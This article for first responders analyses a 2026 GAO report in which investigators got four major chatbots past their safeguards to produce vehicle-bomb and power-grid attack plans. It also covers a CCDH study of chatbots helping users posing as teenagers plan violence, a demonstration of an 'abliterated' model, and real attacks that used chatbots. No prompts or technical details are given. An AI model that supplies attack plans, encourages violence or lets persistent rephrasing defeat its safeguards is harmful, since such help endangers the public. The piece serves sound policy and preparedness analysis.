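# What the GAO's 2026 tests of AI attack planning mean for first responders

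## What the GAO tested and what it found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates and audits for Congress, and most of its reports concern the federal government's own programs. In spring 2026, however, its staff tried to get plans for terrorist attacks in the United States from the four most used AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies that run them. They got one plan from each service, two for vehicle bombings at crowded places and two for attacks on the electrical grid.

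Nobody carried out any of the plans. They still concern first responders because fire, emergency medical, police and dispatch staff would be the first to reach or manage either kind of attack. Trade outlets such as FireRescue1 and EMS1 have asked what first responders should do differently. The answer depends a good deal on what GAO tested.

The results appear in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), dated October 16, 2026 and released to the public on November 18. The report is addressed to Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the ranking member (senior minority-party member) of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, who had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. Hassan has promised an early hearing on AI risks when she takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January. The tests were part of a longer audit, which ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and the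 report is 61 pages long, according to Mascaro's Associated Press article *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

Generative AI is software that creates text, images, audio or video when a user enters a question or instruction, called a prompt. GAO uses "platform" to mean the public-facing service: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or SpaceXAI's Grok. The companies try to prevent misuse by refusing requests, removing content and suspending accounts, measures known as safeguards.

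GAO gave two reasons for worrying about these products. They let a malicious person work faster, and they supply expertise that a less skilled person lacks. Testing the first would require comparing how long the same person takes with and without AI, while testing the second would require having unskilled people use it. GAO did neither, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from its results.

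### How GAO set up the tests

GAO chose two scenarios based on discussions with experts. In one, a user wants help with an improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb, to cause mass casualties. In the other, a user wants help attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. The scenarios reflect the audit's stated aim, which was to describe how commercially available AI could worsen risks to national security and damage the economy.

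GAO chose the four most used AI platforms, based on usage statistics as of April 2026. It randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D, and it reports results only by letter. Claude was one of the four, for example, but readers can't tell whether it produced a bomb plan or a grid plan.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) puts the random assignment in April and confirms that investigators ran the experiment once per platform. That makes four tests, two of the bomb scenario and two of the grid scenario. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), an article in a trade publication on federal technology. This made the tests more realistic, because a company that knows it is being audited can watch the auditor's accounts,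 and the auditor then learns how the product behaves under supervision.

GAO left the prompts and the technical content of the answers out of the public report. That was clearly the right decision, but it means outside researchers cannot repeat the tests or check how persistent the investigators had to be to get the answers.

### The four plans

Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged usable in an attack. Someone else might need more or less time, GAO cautions, depending on their experience, the subject and other factors. The table shows what each platform supplied on method, place and timing.

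| Platform | Method | Place | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | IED in a vehicle | A specific hotel in a major US city | Exact date and time |
| B | IED in a vehicle | A specific convention center in a major US city | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations in a major US city | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations in a major US city | A season of the year |

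A substation is a site where transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way between power lines and customers. FedScoop described both grid plans as drone attacks, but GAO's table lists a drone for one and firearms for the other. The difference is relevant to fire departments because the firearms attack may involve an armed person near the site.

The two bomb plans were designed around crowds, and ABC News reported that their suggested dates and hours matched scheduled public events. Both platforms also gave advice on avoiding the police, and GAO wrote that at least one of the two had given enough information to help someone make a very large bomb without being detected. According to Mascaro, one of the plans also covered the logistics of traveling to the target. In the grid tests, the output included text, a map and an image, and it named equipment and ways to acquire it.

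The blank in Platform C's row is not evidence of better safeguards. A bomb meant to kill people in a building has to go off while they are there, so the plan needs a date. Timing matters much less for an attack meant to cause economic loss through a power cut, so a vaguer answer may have been enough for that task.

GAO sorted the scenarios by the harm intended, whereas responders sort incidents by what they demand of a local system. A mass-casualty incident is an event with more patients than the local emergency medical system can treat in its normal way, so no fixed number of patients defines it. Ten badly injured people from a bus crash may be enough in a county with three ambulances, while a large city might be able to treat them routinely. A vehicle bomb at a full convention center would be a mass-casualty incident almost anywhere. An attack on a substation might injure nobody at the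 site but still strain the emergency medical system over the following days, because some patients and buildings depend on electricity.

The other term is unified command, in which senior officials from several agencies agree on one set of objectives and one plan for an incident, while each continues to direct their own staff. At an ordinary house fire, one fire officer is in charge. A bombing is at once a rescue, a medical emergency, a crime scene and possibly a continuing threat, and no single agency has the legal authority or skill to handle all of it. Fire, police and emergency medical services therefore share command, and at a substation the electric utility would have good reason to join them.

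### How GAO decided that the plans were viable

An AI platform can produce a plan that sounds convincing but is nonsense, so GAO had to check the output without building a bomb or damaging the grid. GAO worked with experts to identify which parts of the plans it could safely validate, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews.

The investigators relied heavily on experts to assess the plans. For the bomb plans, ABC News reported, they consulted a bomb squad commander at the fire department of a major metropolitan area. GAO released an interview with the report in which Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described the outcome. According to FedScoop's summary of the interview, the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. Their judgments are good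 evidence that the technical core of the plans was sound, though they fall short of a demonstration.

The investigators also visited the sites and found errors in the platform's output. In one case, Mascaro reported, the platform had shown roads where there were none, and in another, high walls would have made it difficult to see the targets. It is debatable how reassuring these errors are. An attacker who relied on the plan without visiting might well have failed, but one who visited would have found the same mistakes, while giving guards, staff or neighbors a chance to notice a stranger studying the site.

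GAO nonetheless concluded that the information was viable, meaning sufficient to plan and execute an attack. That judgment covers the plan on paper, not whether a given person could obtain the materials, follow the instructions without injury, keep the plot secret long enough and go through with it. Plots can fail at each of those steps, and the tests did not involve anyone trying to carry one out.

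GAO's wording on this point varies. The highlights at the front of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describe "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", while the report's summary page says the prompts produced "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". An official who reads only the summary will think the tests showed more than they did, because GAO verified information rather than attacks.

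### The safeguards and the 300 prompts

In every test, the investigators' prompts triggered the platform's safeguards, and the investigators then got around them with techniques that GAO calls common.

Walsh said GAO had gone over more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, which he did not name. According to FedScoop's report of his account, the company's representatives classed about a third of the results as benign answers and a third as refusals, and said that in the remaining third the model had steered the user toward something less harmful. The company saw this as evidence that its protections had worked. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said. But he said GAO had still obtained the information it was after.

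The three thirds in the tally account for every answer and include no harmful ones, yet GAO came away with an attack plan. Perhaps the thirds were approximate and a few bad answers were lost in rounding. Or the company may have counted as benign some answers that GAO counted as part of a plan. The second possibility would be more troubling, because a company that cannot recognize a harmful result when it reviews the conversation afterward will have a hard time catching it as it happens. It is unclear from Walsh's remarks which explanation is right.

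If the investigators entered all 300 prompts within the 12 hours, they averaged one about every two and a half minutes. They expected to be refused and kept trying. Their experience might match that of a determined attacker, but not that of a curious teenager with a single question.

Walsh sees the difficulty as inherent in these services because they are meant to be helpful. He said that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology".

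### What the companies said

All four companies wrote to GAO, and the report prints their letters. Each company told GAO that it had improved its models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News, and that it uses several layers of protection. FedScoop reports that the companies generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every harmful use.

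Anthropic's letter is the longest and contains the most disagreement. The company accepted that a persistent enough tester can extract harmful material from an AI model, and said it takes the finding seriously. It said it layers its safeguards because it assumes any one of them can be defeated. But it told GAO that it could not verify the findings, as Mascaro reported, and it objected to the comparison between models.

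The objection to comparing models is sound. Different platforms had different tasks, each had one attempt, and nobody can say whether the bomb scenario or the grid scenario is harder to get past a safeguard. GAO's random assignment and hidden names suggest that it did not want to rank the models either, although presenting the results in four side-by-side columns makes it easy for readers to do so.

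The complaint about verification is harder to assess. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, ABC News reported, and at least one company saw enough of the prompts to sort about 300 of them. Anthropic may have received too little to trace the conversations in its own records. In this complaint, Anthropic was questioning what it could confirm for itself, not denying that the results occurred.

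Google's main point to GAO was that the tests used earlier models and that "we continue to improve our models". About seven months passed between the tests and the report's publication, which is a long time in this industry, so a reader who opens one of these services in late 2026 will probably be using a different model from the one GAO tested. The newer model may be harder to misuse, but it may also be more capable, so that whatever gets past the safeguards is more accurate. The four tests don't show whether either is true, and so far the claims of improvement come only from the companies.

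OpenAI and SpaceXAI said less about the findings. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. In the press accounts of the letters, no company argued that the information GAO obtained was harmless.

### What four tests can show

The GAO's four tests showed that in spring 2026, a person with time and some knowledge of common techniques could get a usable attack plan from any of the country's four most popular AI services, despite the safeguards. In a GAO interview quoted by FedScoop, Walsh concluded that the companies do not fully control the products they run. Four tests are enough to support that conclusion, because a single success proves that the safeguards can be bypassed.

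The GAO's tests show very little about how often an attempt would succeed. Let *p* be the fraction of attempts like GAO's in which a platform produces a usable plan. If *p* were 5%, a single attempt would still succeed one time in twenty, so one success rules out only values of *p* below 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The true rate could be 10% or 100%. Pooling the four tests as four successes in four attempts raises the lower limit to about 47%, the value of *p* at which *p*⁴ equals 0.05. But pooling treats four different products and three methods of attack as if they were one experiment. An "attempt" here also means a session of up to 12 hours by federal investigators. The success rate for anyone else could be far lower, or for a practiced criminal somewhat higher.

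The tests do not settle GAO's concern about less skilled people using AI to plan attacks. The investigators had access to experts and knew what a usable answer looked like. A novice may accept a plan that does not work, or give up after the tenth refusal. It is quite possible that AI helps novices a great deal with this sort of task, but finding out would require observing novices as they try it.

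GAO concedes that the information was not new, but says on the report's summary page that the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured the hours by timing their own sessions. The "weeks or months" is an estimate, because no second team tried to produce the same plans using search engines and libraries, which would have given a measured figure to compare with the 12 hours. The estimate may be about right, but a planner would want to know the actual difference before deciding that the threat has changed.

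GAO concludes that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk", as quoted by Mascaro, but one round of tests in one season can't show growth. That would take at least a second round, with the same tasks, on earlier or later models. Other evidence suggests the risk is growing, including real cases in which the authorities say attackers used chatbots, but it comes from outside the tests.

The findings still matter. The usual complaint about warnings of AI misuse is that they are hypothetical, and GAO has answered it for the planning of an attack, though not for the other steps.

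### No recommendations

GAO reports often end with recommendations to a federal agency, which then has to say whether it agrees, but this one does not. GAO set out to describe a risk, and the products it tested belong to private companies. The report follows its findings with "Concluding Observations," a discussion of the companies' views, and appendices that describe the method and reproduce the companies' letters.

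The table of contents also lists no section for fire departments, emergency medical services or emergency managers, and none on equipment, staffing, training or response. The investigators did consult a bomb squad commander from the fire service, but their question was whether the plans would work.

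## How the emergency-services and security press read the report

GAO released its report early on November 18, 2026. By mid-morning, FireRescue1 and EMS1, two Lexipol-owned trade websites for firefighters and emergency medical staff, had published an article about it. Carey (2026), in *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders*, presented the report as a story about responders, although it made no recommendations for them.

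"Preparedness questions" leaves open whether departments need to change anything. EMS1 used the headline as its page title too, the line that browsers and search engines display. FireRescue1's page title instead ends "What fire and EMS should train on" (EMS stands for emergency medical services). That wording is stronger because it implies that departments have a gap in their training. GAO's tests could not show such a gap, since they examined chatbots and no department took part. To find one, a chief would have to look at the department's own exercises and reviews of past incidents.

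The summary under the headline focuses on a senator's plan to hold a January hearing after tests in which four chatbots generated plans for mass-casualty and grid attacks. The topic tags better show what the editors think the story means for responders. FireRescue1's tags include mass-casualty incidents, mass gatherings, incident command and fire-based EMS. On EMS1, Carey's article is also tagged with EMS training and cybersecurity. Tags are a loose guide because they only help readers browse, but these fit a bombing at a crowded place much better than an attack on a substation.

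Neither site used a tag for utilities, power failures or the grid, although half of GAO's tests concerned the grid. The closest tag, cybersecurity, fits poorly because the two grid plans used physical methods. An EMS manager who took the story for a computer-security matter might forward it to IT, although the medical problem in a long power cut would be patients whose equipment had stopped working.

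The story also departed from the site's earlier coverage of AI. In June, FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) had treated AI as something departments use. It recommended a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for evaluating, deploying and governing AI tools. GAO cites the same framework in its introduction. The framework may help a department buy software for writing incident reports, but it offers little help in preparing for a bombing.

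### What the other outlets stressed

The rest of the coverage included fewer independent reports than articles, because outlets share them. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) appeared in Nextgov/FCW, which covers federal technology, and 17 minutes later in its sister publication Defense One. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* is a version of Mascaro's Associated Press story. The Arizona Daily Star reprinted USA Today's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). Scripps News published its own report, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026).

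Including those from ABC News, FedScoop and Carey, seven articles appeared on at least ten websites. All seven rely on the same four tests, so a chief who saw the story on several websites had not seen independent confirmation of it.

| Article | Where it ran | Main stress in the headline and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | FireRescue1, EMS1 | Preparedness and the January hearing |
| Mascaro | Associated Press, CBS News | The planned Senate hearings |
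| Dille | Nextgov/FCW, Defense One | Safeguards that failed |
| Gliha and Freeman | Scripps News | Safeguards that investigators could bypass, with the grid named before explosives |
| ABC News | ABC News | "Viable" plots despite safeguards |
| FedScoop | FedScoop | Four named products and their "viable terror plans" |
| Meyer | USA Today, Arizona Daily Star | Investigators posing as ordinary users |

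The most common theme in the headlines is failed safeguards, and only Carey's mentions the people who would respond. The difference comes from the readership. Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop write for people who buy and run technology for the federal government and need to know whether an AI company controls its own product, while a fire chief can do nothing about a chatbot's safeguards.

No outlet put speed in its headline, although the ABC News and Associated Press stories both include the 12-hour figure near the top. If AI shortens planning, this probably matters more to police, who would have less time to notice a plot, than to the crew that arrives after an explosion.

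### Errors and loose wording

The headlines differ on who did the planning. GAO's title describes its testers using the platforms to create plans, and Mascaro and Meyer both wrote that investigators got the platforms to plan. Scripps's headline was that generative AI "can plan attacks", and CBS wrote that the "platforms planned" one. The difference matters because if the software did the planning, almost anyone could have got the same result, whereas if experienced investigators planned with its help, much of the skill may have been theirs. Four tests can't show how much each contributed, so GAO's wording is safer to repeat in a briefing.

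CBS added that the platforms did so "when asked to", which makes it sound as if one request was enough. Every platform's safeguards responded, and the investigators had to work around them. Mascaro's article itself reports that the platform in one of the bomb tests at first refused to give detailed instructions.

GAO did not tell the companies who was typing, so Meyer's phrase about investigators "posing as ordinary users" is accurate in that respect. But ordinary users don't have experts to consult, and few would persist through roughly a hundred refusals, a number inferred from one company's tally.

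Several outlets also made it unclear which platform planned which attack. The summaries by Carey, Meyer, and Gliha and Freeman each put four platforms and both kinds of attack into one sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that every chatbot had planned both a bombing and a grid attack. ABC News opened by saying that "the world's leading artificial intelligence platforms" had produced plans for homemade bombs, though only two of the four did. Planners therefore have two tests for each kind of attack, half as many as this coverage suggests.

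FedScoop wrongly described both grid plans as drone attacks. It could have avoided the mistake, since Mascaro had named both methods correctly the day before. A fire department that relied on FedScoop might write a substation plan that doesn't arrange for police to protect its crews from a gunman.

### Hassan's case for action by Congress

Senator Hassan used the strongest language in the coverage. "We need to act now," she told reporters on a conference call, according to Mascaro. In a written statement that FedScoop quotes, she said a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and leave in less than 12 hours with "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She said the threat to public safety was "no longer theoretical" and that, unless Congress acted, it was "a question of when — not if" someone would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack.

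The core of her argument is sound. The information existed, experts judged it usable, and people other than GAO's investigators could have asked for it. She told ABC News that the same information could be deadly in the hands of a terrorist who meant to use it, which is hard to dispute. Her playbook remark goes further, because it assumes that any terrorist could work as quickly as the federal investigators did.

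Hassan's phrase "when, not if" is of little use to someone planning a budget because it fits very different levels of risk. If the chance of a major AI-planned attack somewhere in the country is the same each year and the years are independent, any chance above zero makes at least one attack nearly certain over enough years. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is just under 10%. At 20% a year, it is about 89%. An emergency manager would prepare for these two cases quite differently, and the chance for any one county would be far lower in either.

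The statement also implies that Congress could prevent such an attack. New rules might make the four tested services harder to misuse, but they would do less to prevent misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers.

So far, Hassan has announced a hearing, planned for January 2027, on AI risks and ways to improve safety. A hearing doesn't change laws or fund training, but it could still be useful to fire and EMS organizations because the Senate Homeland Security Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security. Those organizations could ask to testify about what the findings mean for local response.

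Mascaro's article quotes Hassan, GAO and the four companies. It includes no reply from another lawmaker or the administration, so readers cannot tell from it who, if anyone, supports Hassan on any particular measure.

The response to an older recommendation gives some idea of how slowly the federal government moves. In GAO-25-107435, GAO urged the Department of Homeland Security to make a change that would help agencies assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid. Officials replied that they were waiting for a wider review of preparedness and infrastructure policy. They did not expect guidance from that review until June 2026, and said they would then need more time to plan and carry out the work. In February 2026, they estimated that they would finish by March 31, 2027. These replies do not address the November report, but they suggest that counties probably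 won't have federal direction on AI and the grid by the time of Hassan's hearing.

### From a finding about chatbots to a training plan

Chiefs reading this coverage need to distinguish GAO's results from officials' remarks about them and from the conclusions journalists drew for responders. The distinction matters, for example, in judging the idea that departments should now train for AI-planned attacks.

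GAO found that four platforms gave its investigators information that experts considered good enough to use. FedScoop also quotes the report's more dramatic statement that GAO staff "could have caused grave harm" had they been malicious and carried out the plans. The second condition is a big one, because the tests stopped at the planning stage.

The officials' remarks are about companies and laws. Walsh, the GAO audit director, said of the safeguards' failure, "I think that's kind of the story here." He added that an assistive product will help "good guys" and "bad guys" alike. Hassan concluded that Congress should act. Neither mentioned fire engines, ambulances or dispatchers in the remarks the press quoted.

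The call for training is therefore FireRescue1's own inference. It may well be right, but it depends on at least one of two further premises. One is that AI has made these attacks more likely, which GAO believes but did not measure. The other is that departments are poorly prepared for vehicle bombs and substation attacks, whether or not AI helps plan them. A chief can check the second premise locally without waiting for better evidence about chatbots, and an unprepared department already had a reason to train before November 2026.

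### Firehouse's earlier warning about false emergencies

Eighteen months before GAO's report, the fire-service magazine Firehouse published *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (Reddish, 2025), which argued that AI could overwhelm the emergency system with invented incidents, a different danger from the one GAO tested. Reddish is a certified firefighter and emergency medical technician who was then director of external affairs at the Center for AI Policy. Reddish also calls for testing by AI companies and complains that advanced AI faces no safety or transparency requirements, so the article is partly advocacy, though by someone who knows emergency work.

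Reddish asks what a department should do if it has received nine fake reports of a building fire in a row and a tenth comes in. Sending a smaller crew saves resources, but people could die and the department could face legal claims. If nine in ten such calls were false, and nobody could tell which, each new call would still have a one-in-ten chance of being a real fire. Few chiefs would ignore that chance, but a department that sent a full response to every call could run out of engines.

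The evidence comes mainly from a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented incident. The Center for AI Policy held it with Fairfax County, Virginia, on January 30, 2025, for public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts. According to Reddish, the exercise showed that AI could already disrupt 911 centers through cyberattacks, misinformation that damages trust in responders, and generated calls that are almost impossible to tell from real ones.

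In a survey before the exercise, 87% of the emergency responders were slightly or not at all concerned about AI disrupting their operations. By the end, Reddish writes, the "overwhelming majority" of participants were significantly more concerned and believed that AI could disrupt emergency response within six months. This shows that the exercise was persuasive, but it is weaker evidence about the danger, because the organizers chose the scenarios and Reddish gives neither the number of people surveyed nor a percentage for the change.

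The article recommends five steps:

1. Verify unusual orders. Someone could clone a station officer's voice and tell a crew to take its engine out of service, so staff should call back on a known number before they comply.
2. Write procedures for suspected AI-generated false alarms, including when to send crews anyway and how many.
3. Build trusted channels of information with staff, and counter misinformation among both staff and the public.
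4. Train with Mark 1 kits, which are auto-injectors of antidotes to nerve agents, in case AI makes chemical and biological weapons easier to produce.
5. Keep up with the benefits and risks of AI, and include it in the department's routine for tracking new threats.

Calling back is the easiest measure to recommend because it takes almost no effort and works against human impostors as well as cloned voices. The advice on Mark 1 kits addresses only part of the danger Reddish describes, since the kits do nothing against biological agents such as anthrax, which the article also mentions.

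None of the five steps deals with explosives or the electrical grid. That is a little surprising, because Reddish cites the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, in which police said the suspect had used ChatGPT to learn about explosives. The article and GAO's report are about different problems. A crew responding to a bomb planned with AI faces the same injuries, fire and debris as with any other bomb of its size, but AI-generated false calls change the work because the dispatcher has to decide whether there is an emergency.

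A 911 center could face both problems at once. Reddish's example of a suspicious pattern is dozens of similar calls about a nonexistent incident, but a real explosion at a convention center would also bring dozens of similar calls within minutes. A procedure that treated similarity as a sign of fraud would delay help in the case GAO's investigators had in mind. It would be safer to send the first crews at once, then use their reports, a nearby police officer or a nearby camera to confirm what happened before deciding how many more to send.

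## How much AI help changes the threat

An emergency manager who accepts GAO's findings still has to decide whether to expect more attacks, different attacks or neither. That depends on uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the sources already available. A chatbot provides almost no uplift if it repeats what a search engine would have found, even if its answer looks alarming, but it provides a great deal if it helps someone complete a plot they would otherwise have abandoned.

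GAO said that the information was not new, but that the platforms put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. If both claims are right, AI helps attackers by finding, sorting and combining material, not by revealing secrets. If it gets people through that work who would otherwise have given up, there will be more attacks. For people who would have managed anyway, AI mostly lets them attack sooner.

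### Which steps a chatbot can ease

An attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, a plan, materials, a working weapon and a person able to use it. A chatbot can contribute to each of these, but much more to some than to others.

| Step | What a chatbot can ease | What it leaves to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Reinforcing a grievance, or encouraging a user who already has violence in mind | The decision to hurt people |
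| Planning | Gathering and combining information on targets, dates and methods | Checking the plan against the real place |
| Getting materials | Suggesting what to look for | Paying, taking delivery and storing things without anyone noticing |
| Building | Explaining instructions and answering questions | The manual work and the risk of injury |
| Execution | Suggesting an order of events | Traveling, keeping calm and coping with surprises |

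A plot fails if any step fails, so better planning can help only the plots that would otherwise have failed for lack of a good plan. It doesn't help someone who has a good plan but can't get the materials.

How much each step matters also depends on the method of attack. A bomb maker has to complete every step in the table, but a person who already owns a rifle has nothing to build, so help with planning should matter proportionally more for a firearms attack on a substation than for a vehicle bomb.

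The evidence is thinnest on intent. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from a research institute that studies extremism, treats long conversations with chatbots and AI companions as a risk in their own right. It calls for safety tests of longer and escalating conversations, and for responses other than refusing a request or closing an account. But an article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questioned the evidence behind a much-reported warning that chatbots could radicalize people. The warning came from Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism laws for the British government. A person who confides violent ideas to a chatbot may already have held them. Finding out whether the conversations contributed would require comparing similar people who did and did not have them, which can't be done from a criminal case file.

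### What AI supplied in real attacks

The best-known American case is the Las Vegas explosion of January 1, 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel just before it blew up. Seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel was virtually undamaged, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

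Police recovered the questions the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber asked ChatGPT. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked about quantities, where to buy supplies and how to get a phone without identifying himself. Tom's Hardware reported that he entered more than 17 questions within an hour, and those the police displayed were in plain English, with none of the usual wording for getting around safeguards. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and warned him against illegal activity.

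Judging by the facts Sheriff Kevin McMahill presented, AI helped Livelsberger less than McMahill's phrase "game changer" suggests. Livelsberger was an experienced special forces soldier, and the chatbot seems to have saved him some searching. It also did not make the attack succeed. McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more damaging, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force, according to Fortune (2025).

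The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, was far more destructive. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, killed himself, injured others and destroyed the building with a car bomb. Officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

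Federal prosecutors wrote in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions. But they alleged that he also had help from another person, Daniel Park, whom he had met through online forums for people opposed to human procreation. They said Park shipped him large quantities of chemicals, stayed with him for two weeks and ran "experiments" with him in a garage. Those allegations come from a criminal complaint, which is not proof.

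Bartkus attacked 115 days after his AI research, which he did three days before Park arrived on January 25. However quickly the chatbot answered, materials and testing probably accounted for much of that time. The chatbot may have improved the bomb, since the prosecutors' announcement describes what Bartkus researched but not what he learned. Still, a supplier, a partner and a place to experiment are enough to explain most of the difference from Las Vegas.

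In other cases the weapon was a knife or a gun, so the attacker needed little technical knowledge. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. This fits poorly with the idea that AI cuts planning from months to hours, though he may have taken that long because he was still making up his mind.

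After the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the family of a badly wounded child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and became a trusted confidant. No court has yet tested those claims. Security Management reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting, and that she opened a second one. Florida's attorney general widened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 because the suspect in a deadly shooting at Florida State University had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

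The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published the most recent count in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026). It identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. In one case, police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI.

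That number will probably grow whether or not AI makes attacks easier. More than a billion people use these products, investigators have learned to look for chat histories, and plotters who once used search engines will now often use chatbots. News reports may inflate it further. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) covers a raid on the apartment of a "doomsday prepper", for which police evacuated 80 properties. The headline presents AI's role as a question, which is not enough to add the raid to the count.

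### Tests of how readily chatbots help

GAO's investigators had to work around safeguards. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online platforms, wanted to see what would happen if a troubled teenager asked for help without trying to get around them.

Researchers tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Their prompts included plain hints of motive, such as racist remarks. The results, published on March 11, 2026, cover more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

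Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots on average gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not, and only Claude regularly discouraged violence, in 76% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

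The companies disputed the relevance of the results more than the accuracy of the transcripts. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its model. Google said the researchers had used an older model and that some of its replies had been appropriate. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

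Gizmodo found the study alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigor, which seems fair. Seven hundred responses across ten chatbots is about 70 each, which gives ChatGPT's 61% a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if the responses are independent. The true margin is wider because responses within one conversation are not independent. This makes it harder to rank the chatbots, but the overall figure of 75% is too high to be the result of sampling error alone.

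A bigger limitation for emergency planners is that the study measured only whether chatbots were willing to help. It counted a map of a school campus and advice on hunting rifles as "actionable assistance", though a 13-year-old could find both elsewhere. The study did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how much more they would help an attacker. It does show that in late 2025 many users would not have needed to be as persistent as GAO's investigators.

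The two sets of tests also measure different things. Claude refused most consistently in the CCDH study, but a few months later it was among the four platforms that gave GAO a usable plan. Evidently, a product that refuses a teenager's blunt question can still answer an adult who spends hours rephrasing it.

Some models do not refuse at all. On April 22, 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research center, demonstrated such models to House members behind closed doors. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes a comparison from NCITE's research, in which its users asked two models for a plan to attack the America 250 celebration in Washington and harm as many people as possible. The model with its safeguards intact refused. The other had been "abliterated", meaning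 that its refusal mechanism had been disabled, and it gave step-by-step instructions.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said a model took under three seconds to answer his own question about kidnapping a member of Congress. The speed is little evidence of the answer's quality. GAO's experts checked whether plans would work, but Nickel does not mention anyone doing so here.

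The demonstration matters mainly because it shows the limits of what the companies can fix. They cannot monitor or suspend someone who has downloaded a model without safeguards, and Representative Andy Ogles remarked that most of the tools demonstrated were easy to get. Planners can therefore expect improvements to ChatGPT or Gemini to reduce the threat only if attackers keep using them.

### The case for a large effect

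Those who expect AI to help attackers substantially point out that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can answer follow-up questions. A person who gets stuck with a book or a video has to find someone to ask, which is difficult and risky. Bartkus allegedly had help from Park. If a chatbot can provide even part of a knowledgeable partner's help, people working alone could attempt attacks that used to need a group.

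The best evidence that AI help can change the threat comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied AI use by Boko Haram and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province, through interviews with militants. ADF Magazine reported that she found the groups had specialized AI units and internal training, and that AI had helped them plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. "We used it a lot," one former member told her. According to ICCT, the militants also used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful.

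This is stronger evidence than any test with invented users, because the people involved had used the AI's answers. But its relevance to an American fire chief is limited, because Boko Haram already had weapons, territory and experienced bomb makers. AI was improving a working organization, and it doesn't follow that AI could replace one for someone acting alone.

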